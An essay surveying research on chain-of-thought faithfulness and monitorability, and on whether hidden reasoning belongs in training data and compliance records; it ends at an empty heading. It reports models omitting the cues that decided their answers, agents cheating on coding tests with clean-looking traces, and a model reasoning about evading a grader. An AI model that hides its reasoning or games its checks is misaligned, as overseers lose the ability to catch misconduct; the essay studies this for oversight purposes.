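# The case for excluding hidden chain-of-thought from training data and compliance records

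## What is hidden chain-of-thought, and what would excluding it mean?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) is the text a language model generates as intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Many current models generate it by default. Hidden chain-of-thought is chain-of-thought that the companies involved do not show to the user or to the person the answer affects. Most chain-of-thought from commercial models is hidden.

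When a model helps decide about loans, medical treatment, employment or benefits, someone has to decide what happens to its hidden chain-of-thought afterwards. Advocates of exclusion argue that it should be kept out of both the data that trains later models and the compliance record, which is the material an organisation keeps to show a regulator, court, auditor or affected person how it made a decision. Opponents reply that the reasoning is too useful for monitoring and investigation to throw away.

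In an invented example, a loan applicant earns 4,000 a month and owes 1,900 in monthly debt payments. The lender's rule caps debt payments at 43 per cent of income. The applicant's payments are 47.5 per cent of income, so the lender declines the application. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model to make or support decisions. The company that supplies the model is the provider.

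### From question to trace to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these steps.

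Developers normally trained earlier models to answer directly after the prompt. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes how developers train a reasoning model to generate a chain-of-thought first, using reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that turn out well. The raw trace is that chain-of-thought exactly as generated. Markers separate it from the answer, but the same process generates both. In the loan case, the model receives the application and the lender's rules. Before answering, it might generate a few lines that divide 1,900 by 4,000, compare 47.5 with 43, raise and drop the question of whether overtime counts as income, and repeat the comparison.

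The model uses these lines to work out its answer. The computation behind any single token has a limited length, so a long calculation has to pass through the text, where later steps can use the results of earlier ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that standard architectures cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without the chain-of-thought.

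Still, a trace is output. The model performs an enormous number of arithmetical operations between one token and the next, but only the token the software picks reaches the text. Nothing transcribes the operations into words. The providers' documentation fits this description. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, calls the reasoning text "still generated content, like the text block that follows it". Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes models trained to generate a thinking process as part of the response, and OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output tokens.

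So the loan model could write out a correct division and decline the application because of the result. It could also write out the same division when something else in the application, such as the address, decided the answer. The trace might read identically in both cases. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, and measuring it takes experiments because reading the trace isn't enough.

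Researchers often treat the trace as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) counts how many papers on chain-of-thought present it as a way to make models interpretable. The average is 25 per cent, but the share is 38 per cent in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and 63 per cent in autonomous systems (17 of 27). The sample included only four papers on AI in law, one of which presented it this way.

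### Four things an observer may see

People may mean quite different things by "the model's reasoning." In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) order these things by how far they are from the model's computation.

The internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, are the closest record of how the model reaches its answer. A researcher with access to the model can measure them, or alter them and see whether the answer changes. The raw trace is the next closest, followed by the reasoning summary, a shortened or filtered account that a provider releases in place of the raw trace. The user-facing explanation is the furthest away and consists of stated reasons, written for a reader. In the loan case, it is the sentence in the decision letter: "Your debt payments are 47.5 per cent of your income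 and our limit is 43."

Each step away from the computation can lose or add information. A summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the summary of the loan trace omits the question about overtime, a reviewer will assume the income figure was undisputed. The letter may go further and favour clarity or persuasion over accuracy about the process. Li and colleagues tested only activations and raw traces, so they argue that these later losses occur but did not measure them. The losses are still plausible, and a lender that files a summary should know that it differs from the raw trace.

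Being able to see a trace also doesn't guarantee that a monitor can use it. Li and colleagues count a step as faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. Monitorability is a separate property, the degree to which a monitor can detect a given behaviour from a model's reasoning and output. They test for it by checking whether the monitor beats a simple baseline on unseen cases. In one of their studies, three AI judges graded a model's analyses of computer code for security flaws, with access to the code, the full trace, the final answer and the reference answer. The judges picked exactly the right grade 42 per cent of the time, whereas giving every analysis the most common grade would have been right 53 per cent of the time.

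### What customers currently receive

A deployer usually accesses a commercial model through an API, the interface its software uses to send requests and receive replies. The developer guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*Gemini thinking*, as of June 2026) describe similar arrangements.

| Provider | By default | On request | In encrypted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer and a count of reasoning tokens | Reasoning summary | Reasoning tokens, when the customer opts out of storage at OpenAI |
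| Anthropic (newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2) | Answer and an empty thinking block | Reasoning summary | Full reasoning, in a "signature" field |
| Google | Answer | Reasoning summary | Reasoning state, in a "signature" field |

None of the three returns a readable raw trace through these interfaces, though all three charge for the tokens in it. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarising, and it uses a different model from the one the customer called to write the summary. It also warns that several of its models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI gives distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a reason for restricting how customers carry reasoning from one model or organisation to another. Google Cloud describes what users see in its Agent Studio console as the full thinking process in one place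 and as a summarised one in another.

A summary may also be blank. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecast judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in 22 cases, using three kinds of prompt. Average reasoning length ranged from about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens per case, and the visible assessments from about 960 to 1,340. The summary was empty in 50 per cent of cases with the plainest prompt, 20 per cent with an expert's step-by-step instructions, and 7 per cent with a strategy drawn from the court's official guide. The sample is small, but the result matters to a lender planning to file summaries. Raina and colleagues graded only the final assessment and treated the hidden reasoning as a scratchpad, comparable to a student's notes in an examination or the court's own undisclosed deliberations.

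The encrypted copies let a model pick up its earlier reasoning in a later turn. Customers store them and send them back but cannot read them. A lender that logs complete API replies may therefore already hold the model's raw traces, encrypted so that neither its auditors nor the applicant can read them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends a convention under which the software returns the raw trace unless the request excludes it. A lender that runs such a model on its own machines decides what happens to every trace, but one that rents a hosted model decides only about summaries and sealed copies, and the provider decides the rest.

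### Monitoring, training and record-keeping

In live monitoring, a second system reads the trace while the model works and can raise an alarm or block an action. OpenAI's *chain of thought monitoring* describes an experiment with a coding agent, a model that takes actions as well as writing text. The agent had to make software tests pass while a monitor read its chain-of-thought, actions and outputs. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests instead of writing working code. A lender could use a monitor to hold back a decision if the trace mentioned the applicant's religion, for example.

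A developer can use a trace in training by rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself, or by teaching a later model to imitate logged traces. In both cases the trace becomes a training target. Record-keeping means storing the trace so that someone can later consult it as an account of the decision.

The exclusion argument concerns training and record-keeping. It leaves live monitoring alone, and the training half in fact relies on monitoring being worth protecting.

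### The argument, step by step

The two halves have different supporters and need different premises. For training, the argument runs:

1. A monitor can catch misconduct in a trace only if the misconduct shows there.
2. Training that rewards or penalises a trace for how it reads can teach a model to generate acceptable-looking reasoning while its conduct stays the same.
3. Imitation of logged traces carries a related risk, because whoever selects the examples will tend to pick reasoning that reads well, and reasoning that reads well may not be faithful.
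4. Therefore developers should not use hidden reasoning from consequential decisions as a training target.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts the premises about monitoring and about rewarding appearances, but its conclusion is weaker than the one above. It asks developers, "all else equal", to avoid training the chain-of-thought for purposes other than better outputs and actions. It also allows that process supervision, which grades intermediate steps, may prove worth the reduction in monitorability. The Forum's brief does not cover the premise about imitation, which needs separate evidence. The conclusion also cannot mean that training leaves traces unchanged, because rewarding good answers already shapes the reasoning that leads to them.

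For records, the argument runs:

1. A compliance record should let an outsider check how an organisation made a decision.
2. A trace may omit or misstate what decided the answer.
3. A trace may contain private or irrelevant material, and outsiders have no easy way to validate it.
4. The evidence state, meaning the checkable facts as they stood at the time (inputs, sources, rules, versions, actions and human review), supports the outsider's check without the trace.
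5. Therefore the trace should not be part of the compliance record.

The starting premise is close to what Brandes (2026) asks of any decision record in *Record Sufficiency*. The clearest support for the other premises comes from Zhu and Wang (2026), whose *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* covers agents that query databases, export files or change records. They argue that keeping a model's rationale "is not equivalent to preserving trustworthy evidence". Raw traces can contain private inputs, proprietary prompts and instructions planted by outsiders. In their design, the model must instead make structured claims about the action it proposes, and a server checks those claims against facts it holds independently. The ordinary evidence file omits model traces.

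The loan example extends the original argument to lending, where it is easy to defend. Anyone with the two amounts, the limit and the version of the rule can redo the division, and the trace adds nothing to that check. The claim that the evidence state suffices is most open to doubt for a hiring decision that depends on how a model weighed a career history, because there is no calculation to redo.

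### Strict and moderate exclusion

On a strict reading, nobody stores the trace. A monitor may read it while the model works, and then the system deletes it. Some providers require customers to send encrypted reasoning back during a task that uses software tools, so even a strict rule would have to let customers keep the encrypted copy until the task ends. On a moderate reading, an organisation may store the trace separately from the compliance record, but may not use it for training or as the official account of the decision.

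The difference matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the lender discovers in March that its model misread income figures in January. Under the strict rule, the traces no longer exist, so investigators have to work from the inputs, the outputs and fresh runs of the model. Under the moderate rule, they can ask for access to the stored traces. Zhu and Wang's proposal about the ordinary evidence file is compatible with either rule.

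By contrast, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay from June 2025, argues that businesses using AI in critical applications should have access to full reasoning traces, partly because outsiders have few ways to test whether a summary matches the trace behind it. This demand concerns who may see the traces, and a moderate exclusion rule could grant much of it. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure, arguing that an audience would pressure developers to sanitise the reasoning. Compliance records are seldom public, but regulators, courts and applicants may read them, and a provider that expected its traces to end up there would have a similar motive to tidy those traces.

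## Does the written reasoning show what decided the answer?

The case against filing traces in a compliance record depends on the premise that a trace may omit or misstate what decided the answer. Researchers test this by planting a deciding factor and checking whether it appears in the trace.

### The hint test

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, the researcher counts it as influenced by the cue and checks whether the trace mentions the cue. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose trace mentions it.

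Suppose a lender takes 200 applications that its model approved and adds a note to each: "A senior underwriter would decline this one." The model now declines 50 of them, and 20 of those 50 traces mention the note. The faithfulness rate is 20/50, or 40 per cent. The rate leaves out the other 150 applications because the note didn't change the model's decision on them.

A model may give a different answer on a second run even without a cue, so the rate has to be corrected for chance. If 10 of the 50 applications would have flipped anyway, the cue did not influence those answers, and excluding them makes the rate 20/40, or 50 per cent. This correction can be large. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any cue. The model got 52 questions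 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time.

### What the tests have found

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they ordered the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked whichever option was in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering.

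Reasoning models came later and did better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a non-reasoning model from the same company. By Young's account, Anthropic's study of the same year, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in only 25 per cent of influenced cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The traces that left the cue out also tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a trace is thorough.

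Young's own experiment covered 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed the answer 10,276 times, and the trace acknowledged the cue in 69.7 per cent of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, with almost no relation to model size. Traces acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9 per cent, and a claim that the model had given the same answer before 35.5 per cent. Loan files contain plenty of material like the last two cues, such as a branch manager's comment or an earlier refusal.

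These percentages depend partly on how the traces are graded. Young graded the same cases again using a keyword search followed by a panel of three models, and the overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent. For the professor's opinion, it rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. Part of the reason is that a keyword search counts any mention of the cue, whereas the main grader checked whether the trace relied on it. DeepSeek-R1 has scored 39, 59 and 74.8 per cent in three studies. Young attributes the gap between the lowest and highest figures to more explicit cues, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. All three studies found a substantial share of omissions, but a lender can't assume that any of these rates applies to its own model and files.

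Young also compared traces with the answers that followed them. A rough keyword search found the cue in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the figures were 93 per cent and zero. This weakens the case for discarding the trace and filing the model's stated reasons in its place, because the stated reasons omitted the cue far more often. Excluding the trace makes sense only if the record is based on the evidence state.

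Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure from 9,154 trials on 11 models. When given an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the cue in 394 of 1,908 trials (20.7 per cent). Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8 per cent). But when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4 per cent of the time. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

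The data don't support that much. The 20.7 per cent covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and leaving out a hint that had no effect isn't unfaithful. Mehta searched the responses for keywords, and OpenAI doesn't return raw traces, so the 2 per cent for GPT-5.2 describes its visible text. The 99.4 per cent is weak evidence because it counts yes answers to a leading question. When Mehta instructed models to look for hints, they reported them in 68.2 per cent of 220 trials that contained none. The paper's tally of outcomes also lists 317 trials in which a model followed the hint, left it out and then denied noticing it, but the reported confirmation rates allow only about 33 denials.

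Mehta tested the obvious remedy, which is to instruct the model to disclose anything that might sway it. Mentions of the hint rose to 100 per cent in the main experiment and to between 85 and 90 per cent in a follow-up with more kinds of hint. But in a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent under the instruction, and the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent. The comparison didn't use matched questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the change. Still, a lender that added such an instruction would need to check that it hadn't made decisions worse.

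### Changing the trace and asking why

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put their cue in the reasoning trace instead of the question. They asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each of the 50 lists had an item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein among the scientists. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave Einstein out, and the model continued as though it had written the sentence itself. Some reasons were plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name) and some were extreme (hatred of humans). Finally, they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

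| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that kept the item | Explanations that gave the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without an insertion, the item appeared in more than 99 per cent of lists. Changing the trace therefore changed the answer, which counts against the idea that traces have no effect on answers. It doesn't show that an ordinary trace contains everything that influenced the answer.

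When asked to explain their lists, models typically gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as covering a diversity of fields. The disclosure rates are probably somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues asked for an explanation after all 30,000 altered runs, including those in which the model had kept the item. For DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons, the rate among lists that dropped the item could be as high as 63 per cent. For extreme reasons, the rates of 1 to 18 per cent would stay low even after this correction. Lists of famous scientists are very different from credit decisions, but a lender that answers a complaint by asking its model why it declined the applicant should not treat the reply as evidence of the cause.

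### Evidence from inside the model

Hint tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs, but Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b while the models generated their traces. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations partway through. As a check, they cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. They then gave the same partial traces to another model, which had to identify the answer the text had reached, if any. When the probe can predict the answer long before a reader of the text can, the model has in effect settled on an answer while the text still reads as undecided. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

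On general-knowledge questions that mostly need recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, and the reader matched its accuracy later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90 per cent confident before DeepSeek-R1 had generated any reasoning, yet the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and worked through all four options three times.

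On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, the probe and the reader both started low and improved together. The paper measures the mismatch as the difference between their rates of improvement, so zero means the text keeps pace with the activations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

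Some features of the text did track what was happening inside the model. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was not confident throughout. But if the model had reached its decision by the first line, a trace that weighs income against debts for two pages may have had little to do with that decision, even if the reasons it gives are true.

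Anthropic has found reasoning in its own frontier models' activations that was missing from their written text. In a training episode, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to keep a grader from detecting what it had done, and none of that reasoning appeared in its scratchpad. The episode comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on the model's abilities and risks, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, summarises it in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. This was a single episode, and Anthropic notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. In its assessment of the later Mythos 5, Anthropic still describes reasoning about being graded as "not always verbalized".

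*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that frontier models can do consequential computation that leaves no readable trace in their output. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept loan model whose reasoning justified its decisions without disclosing the rule that determined them.

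### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues make a general case against using chain-of-thought to interpret models. They set three conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must be sound, and they must be causally relevant, so that reversing a step would change the conclusion. The explanation must also be complete, disclosing all the causes that mattered.

They expect traces to keep failing these conditions because a model computes along many paths at once and a text can follow only one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, for example, researchers found that its activations combined something like a lookup table of approximate sums with features for exact addition. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Other traces contain an error, such as giving a triangle's long side as 16, and then use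 the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

Barez and colleagues recommend keeping chain-of-thought for communication, but never treating it as sufficient without separate causal tests. They also take seriously the argument that faithfulness doesn't matter. A model may reach a diagnosis by matching similar cases and then explain it from the textbook, and the explanation can still help a doctor check the diagnosis. That's true, but the doctor is checking it against the patient's results, and needs those results more than the trace.

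Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply most directly in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, where they argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any short account of a large parallel computation has to leave things out, and it may omit one cause but still be accurate about the others.

They first reproduced the earlier negative result on three small models, where the hint test marked at least 80 per cent of traces as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same traces. One makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

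Next they sampled many traces per question and asked how likely at least one of them was to mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance rose to nearly 90 per cent over 16 attempts for Google's Gemma model but stayed below 50 per cent for the two Llama models. Extra attempts made little difference for cues hidden in metadata or formatting.

Zaman and Srivastava's last experiment separates two ways a cue can affect the answer. The direct effect is the rise in the probability of the hinted answer when the cue is added to the question but the original trace is kept. The indirect effect, which passes through the trace, is the rise when the original question is kept but the trace is replaced with one the model generated under the cue. If, to use invented numbers, that replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, the indirect effect is 0.20. Zaman and Srivastava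 used only traces that never mentioned the cue, and with the professor's opinion they found an indirect effect for every model and task, so even these traces carried part of the cue's influence.

This is a good defence of traces as research material, and the version Zaman and Srivastava published in 2026 extends the work to reasoning models. The defence is weaker for traces as records, because a compliance file holds only one trace for each decision. That trace may omit the underwriter's note even if one of 16 would have mentioned it. If the note decided the case, an applicant who reads a trace without it has been misled, whether a researcher would call the trace unfaithful or incomplete.

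### When a task forces the steps into the text

A second reply is that traces do omit things, but how much they omit depends on the task. According to METR's (2025) summary, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that chain-of-thought is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can use a hint like "the professor says B" without writing anything down, but it can't do a long calculation that way.

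METR tested the idea by making the clues harder. It used mathematics problems that the models could not solve on their own and that had whole-number answers instead of multiple-choice options, so guessing was very unlikely to work. Each problem came with one of 131 clues. Some gave the answer outright, while others had to be worked out, for instance by counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR measured each clue's difficulty by asking the model to solve it without written reasoning. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 per cent or less, the clue counted as requiring chain-of-thought. The three kinds of clue that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were all trivial by this measure, as the models could use them without written reasoning.

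METR examined 21,272 runs with clues hard enough to require written steps and found three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Even those three may have been labelling errors. Specialists spent 119 hours writing prompts to make the models hide their working, but could not change this result. METR also found that a second model could usually tell from the trace that the first had used a clue, even an easy one.

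METR's findings depend on the standard of success. METR accepted a trace if it showed every major step, even when the trace misdescribed where the steps came from. In one of its illustrations, the trace attributes the numbers to a dream and then does the clue's arithmetic correctly. Under the stricter standard, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also instructed the models to use the clues and calls its own set-up quite unnatural. More recently, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reported monitoring failures on tasks where the model needs its written reasoning.

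The evidence on both sides is reasonably consistent. The written reasoning often omits simple influences on the answer, while long computations mostly appear in it, though sometimes with a misleading description.

### Which kind of task is a loan, triage or hiring decision?

Most of these decisions look closer to the easy kind. In the simple loan case, the model divides one number by another and compares the result with a limit. In triage, it uses a short list of symptoms and readings to assign a patient to one of a few urgency categories, which is closer to recall than to a long derivation. That comparison is an inference, because none of these experiments tested triage. For hiring, METR lists taking protected characteristics into account when reviewing a résumé among the simple behaviours that may be undetectable in a trace. Zaman and Srivastava are more optimistic about traces, but for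 this problem they cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who reduced racial and gender bias in model-based hiring by altering the model's internal representations.

A harder case, such as a self-employed applicant with four years of accounts, two businesses and a seasonal income, may require a calculation that the model can't do without writing it down. The trace would then probably show that calculation. But METR's finding concerns the particular behaviour a reviewer is looking for, and a bias can be simple even when the file is difficult. The model could write out every line of the income calculation and still decline a borderline applicant because of the postcode. An auditor could also redo the calculation from the accounts, without the trace.

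## What happens when reasoning is rewarded or penalised in training?

Suppose the lender finds that some of its model's traces mention the applicant's postcode. It could penalise those traces in training until the mentions stop. But the model might keep using the postcode to decide applications, and the traces would no longer show it.

### Why a penalty can favour clean-looking cheating

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score is the reward. A developer who wants cleaner reasoning can have a monitor read each trace and deduct something whenever it flags one:

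reward = task reward − penalty weight × flag

The flag is 1 if the monitor finds a problem in the trace and 0 otherwise. In an invented coding task, the model has to make a set of tests pass, and the penalty weight is 0.5. Honest work passes 60 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average, while cheating by editing the tests always passes.

| Attempt | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
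| Honest work | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheating with candid reasoning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheating with clean reasoning | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would earn 1.0, so training would not favour clean reasoning. With it, cheating that the reasoning admits earns less than honest work, but cheating with clean reasoning still earns the most.

The outcome also depends on when each kind of attempt first appears, because training can only reinforce what the model actually does. If the reasoning reveals nearly every early cheat, honest work scores highest and cheating declines. Once the model produces a few cheats that its reasoning doesn't reveal, those score highest instead.

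A heavier penalty helps only if the monitor catches some of the clean traces. If the penalty's weight is w and the monitor catches a share p of these traces, cheating with clean reasoning earns an average reward of 1 − w × p, which is less than 0.6 only when w × p exceeds 0.4. With a weight of 0.5, the monitor would have to catch more than 80 per cent of them.

### OpenAI's experiment with a monitor in the reward

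In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried including a monitor in the training reward, with good reason: access to the model's reasoning had helped a monitor catch cheating. While OpenAI was training a frontier model on coding tasks, the model found two tricks that worked on almost all of them, quitting before all the tests had run and raising an error that skipped them. A GPT-4o monitor caught 60 per cent of these cheats when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95 per cent when it could also read the trace.

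For the training experiment, the researchers used a less advanced agent and left the tests editable, although the prompt told the agent not to touch them. This let them count cheating directly. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test as the agent had left them but failed once the agent's changes to the tests were undone. One agent was rewarded for passing the tests, and a second for passing them without triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its trace.

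The first agent cheated more and more, but it wrote so openly about cheating in its traces that by halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case. The second agent produced more genuine solutions and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one typical trace, the agent considered a few strategies and which files to look at, then edited a test so that it would pass trivially.

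Light pressure produced real gains. In a further comparison, Baker and colleagues drew up to 32 attempts per problem from each agent and kept the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent gave more genuine solutions than the unpenalised agent and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of accepted cheats began to climb quickly, while the unpenalised agent's stayed low. The arithmetic predicts this pattern if clean cheats are rare at first.

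A developer could stop training while penalising the trace still helps, but only with a count of cheats that doesn't depend on the trace. Baker and colleagues had such a count only because they built their tasks to provide it. They conclude that it may be safer to leave the trace unrestricted and accept somewhat worse or more expensive models, a sacrifice they call a monitorability tax.

The set-up made cheating fairly easy to hide. The cheats were simple, and the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions, which would have clearly shown an edited test. A more elaborate cheat might require the agent to write out reasoning that is hard to disguise.

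### Clean traces without any penalty

Keeping the trace out of the reward does not always keep it monitorable. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models, far smaller than frontier models, on three tasks with a loophole. In the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. On two of the three tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even though the reward depended only on the answer. The traces read like genuine working, with correct intermediate steps, but the final answer exploited the loophole.

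Adding a reward for traces that passed the monitor worsened the results on all three tasks. On the coding task, cheating fell for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned with misleading reasoning that the monitor failed to catch, much as it had at OpenAI.

A second model also rated how completely each trace explained its answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the coding task, traces from models trained under monitor pressure scored 1.67, against 0.81 for traces from models trained on the task reward alone. On the mathematics task, the scores were 3.27 and 2.13. But the monitor was worse at detecting cheating from the higher-scoring group of traces, so an auditor who judged traces by how thorough they looked would have trusted the wrong ones.

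Baker and colleagues list several other ways training might put pressure on a reasoning trace. The same parameters generate the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to meet a content policy may change the reasoning too. If users see reasoning summaries and choose between responses, their choices reward whatever made the summary appealing. These effects are probably weaker than those of a direct penalty, but Baker and colleagues did not measure them.

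### The accidental grading incidents of 2026

Even companies that intend to keep reasoning out of the reward have failed to do so. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning traces in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to episodes that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office-related tasks, or a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases the code included preference models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

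Anthropic does not know whether this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning significantly, but thinks it is plausible that it had some effect on opaque reasoning or secret-keeping. In one mildly reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Performance did not suffer, so the model was not storing useful information in unusual wording, though the test cannot detect reasoning the model left out.

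*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is much more critical. Redwood counts this as at least the second independent technical error of its kind. An earlier one exposed traces in under 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so.

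Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 per cent of inputs contain a trace, a random 100 will almost certainly include one, whereas at 0.01 per cent the chance is about 1 in 100. Redwood also proposes an automatic check, in which the developer alters only the trace and sees whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

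The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then disclosed that it, too, had accidentally graded reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI built a system to detect this, ran it over past training runs and found graders that had read reasoning traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts.

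OpenAI concluded that the damage was unlikely to be substantial. Graders that could see the trace gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, though it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately graded traces, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments used more graded samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

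Redwood mostly agrees, and says this evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. It still worries about rare statements. Suppose one in 1,000 affected traces mentioned a power-seeking goal, and the grader marked down only those. Training could remove the mentions without changing the overall monitorability score. Those traces would be 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 per cent of attempts affected, or 15 in a million (Redwood's text mistakenly gives ten times that). They would still contain about 150 million tokens, based on Redwood's rough guess of ten trillion for the whole run. Redwood puts the chance that the accident suppressed such disclosures at around 3 per cent.

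Redwood also points out that readers have to take some of OpenAI's evidence on trust, and that the case would not convince someone who suspected selective reporting. It warns against focusing only on these accidents, because training pressure on answers and imitation of earlier models' outputs may have affected reasoning more.

The two incidents therefore add little evidence that grading traces does harm at these levels. They are better evidence that enforcing a rule against grading hidden reasoning requires someone to check what the graders receive.

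### How well can models control their reasoning?

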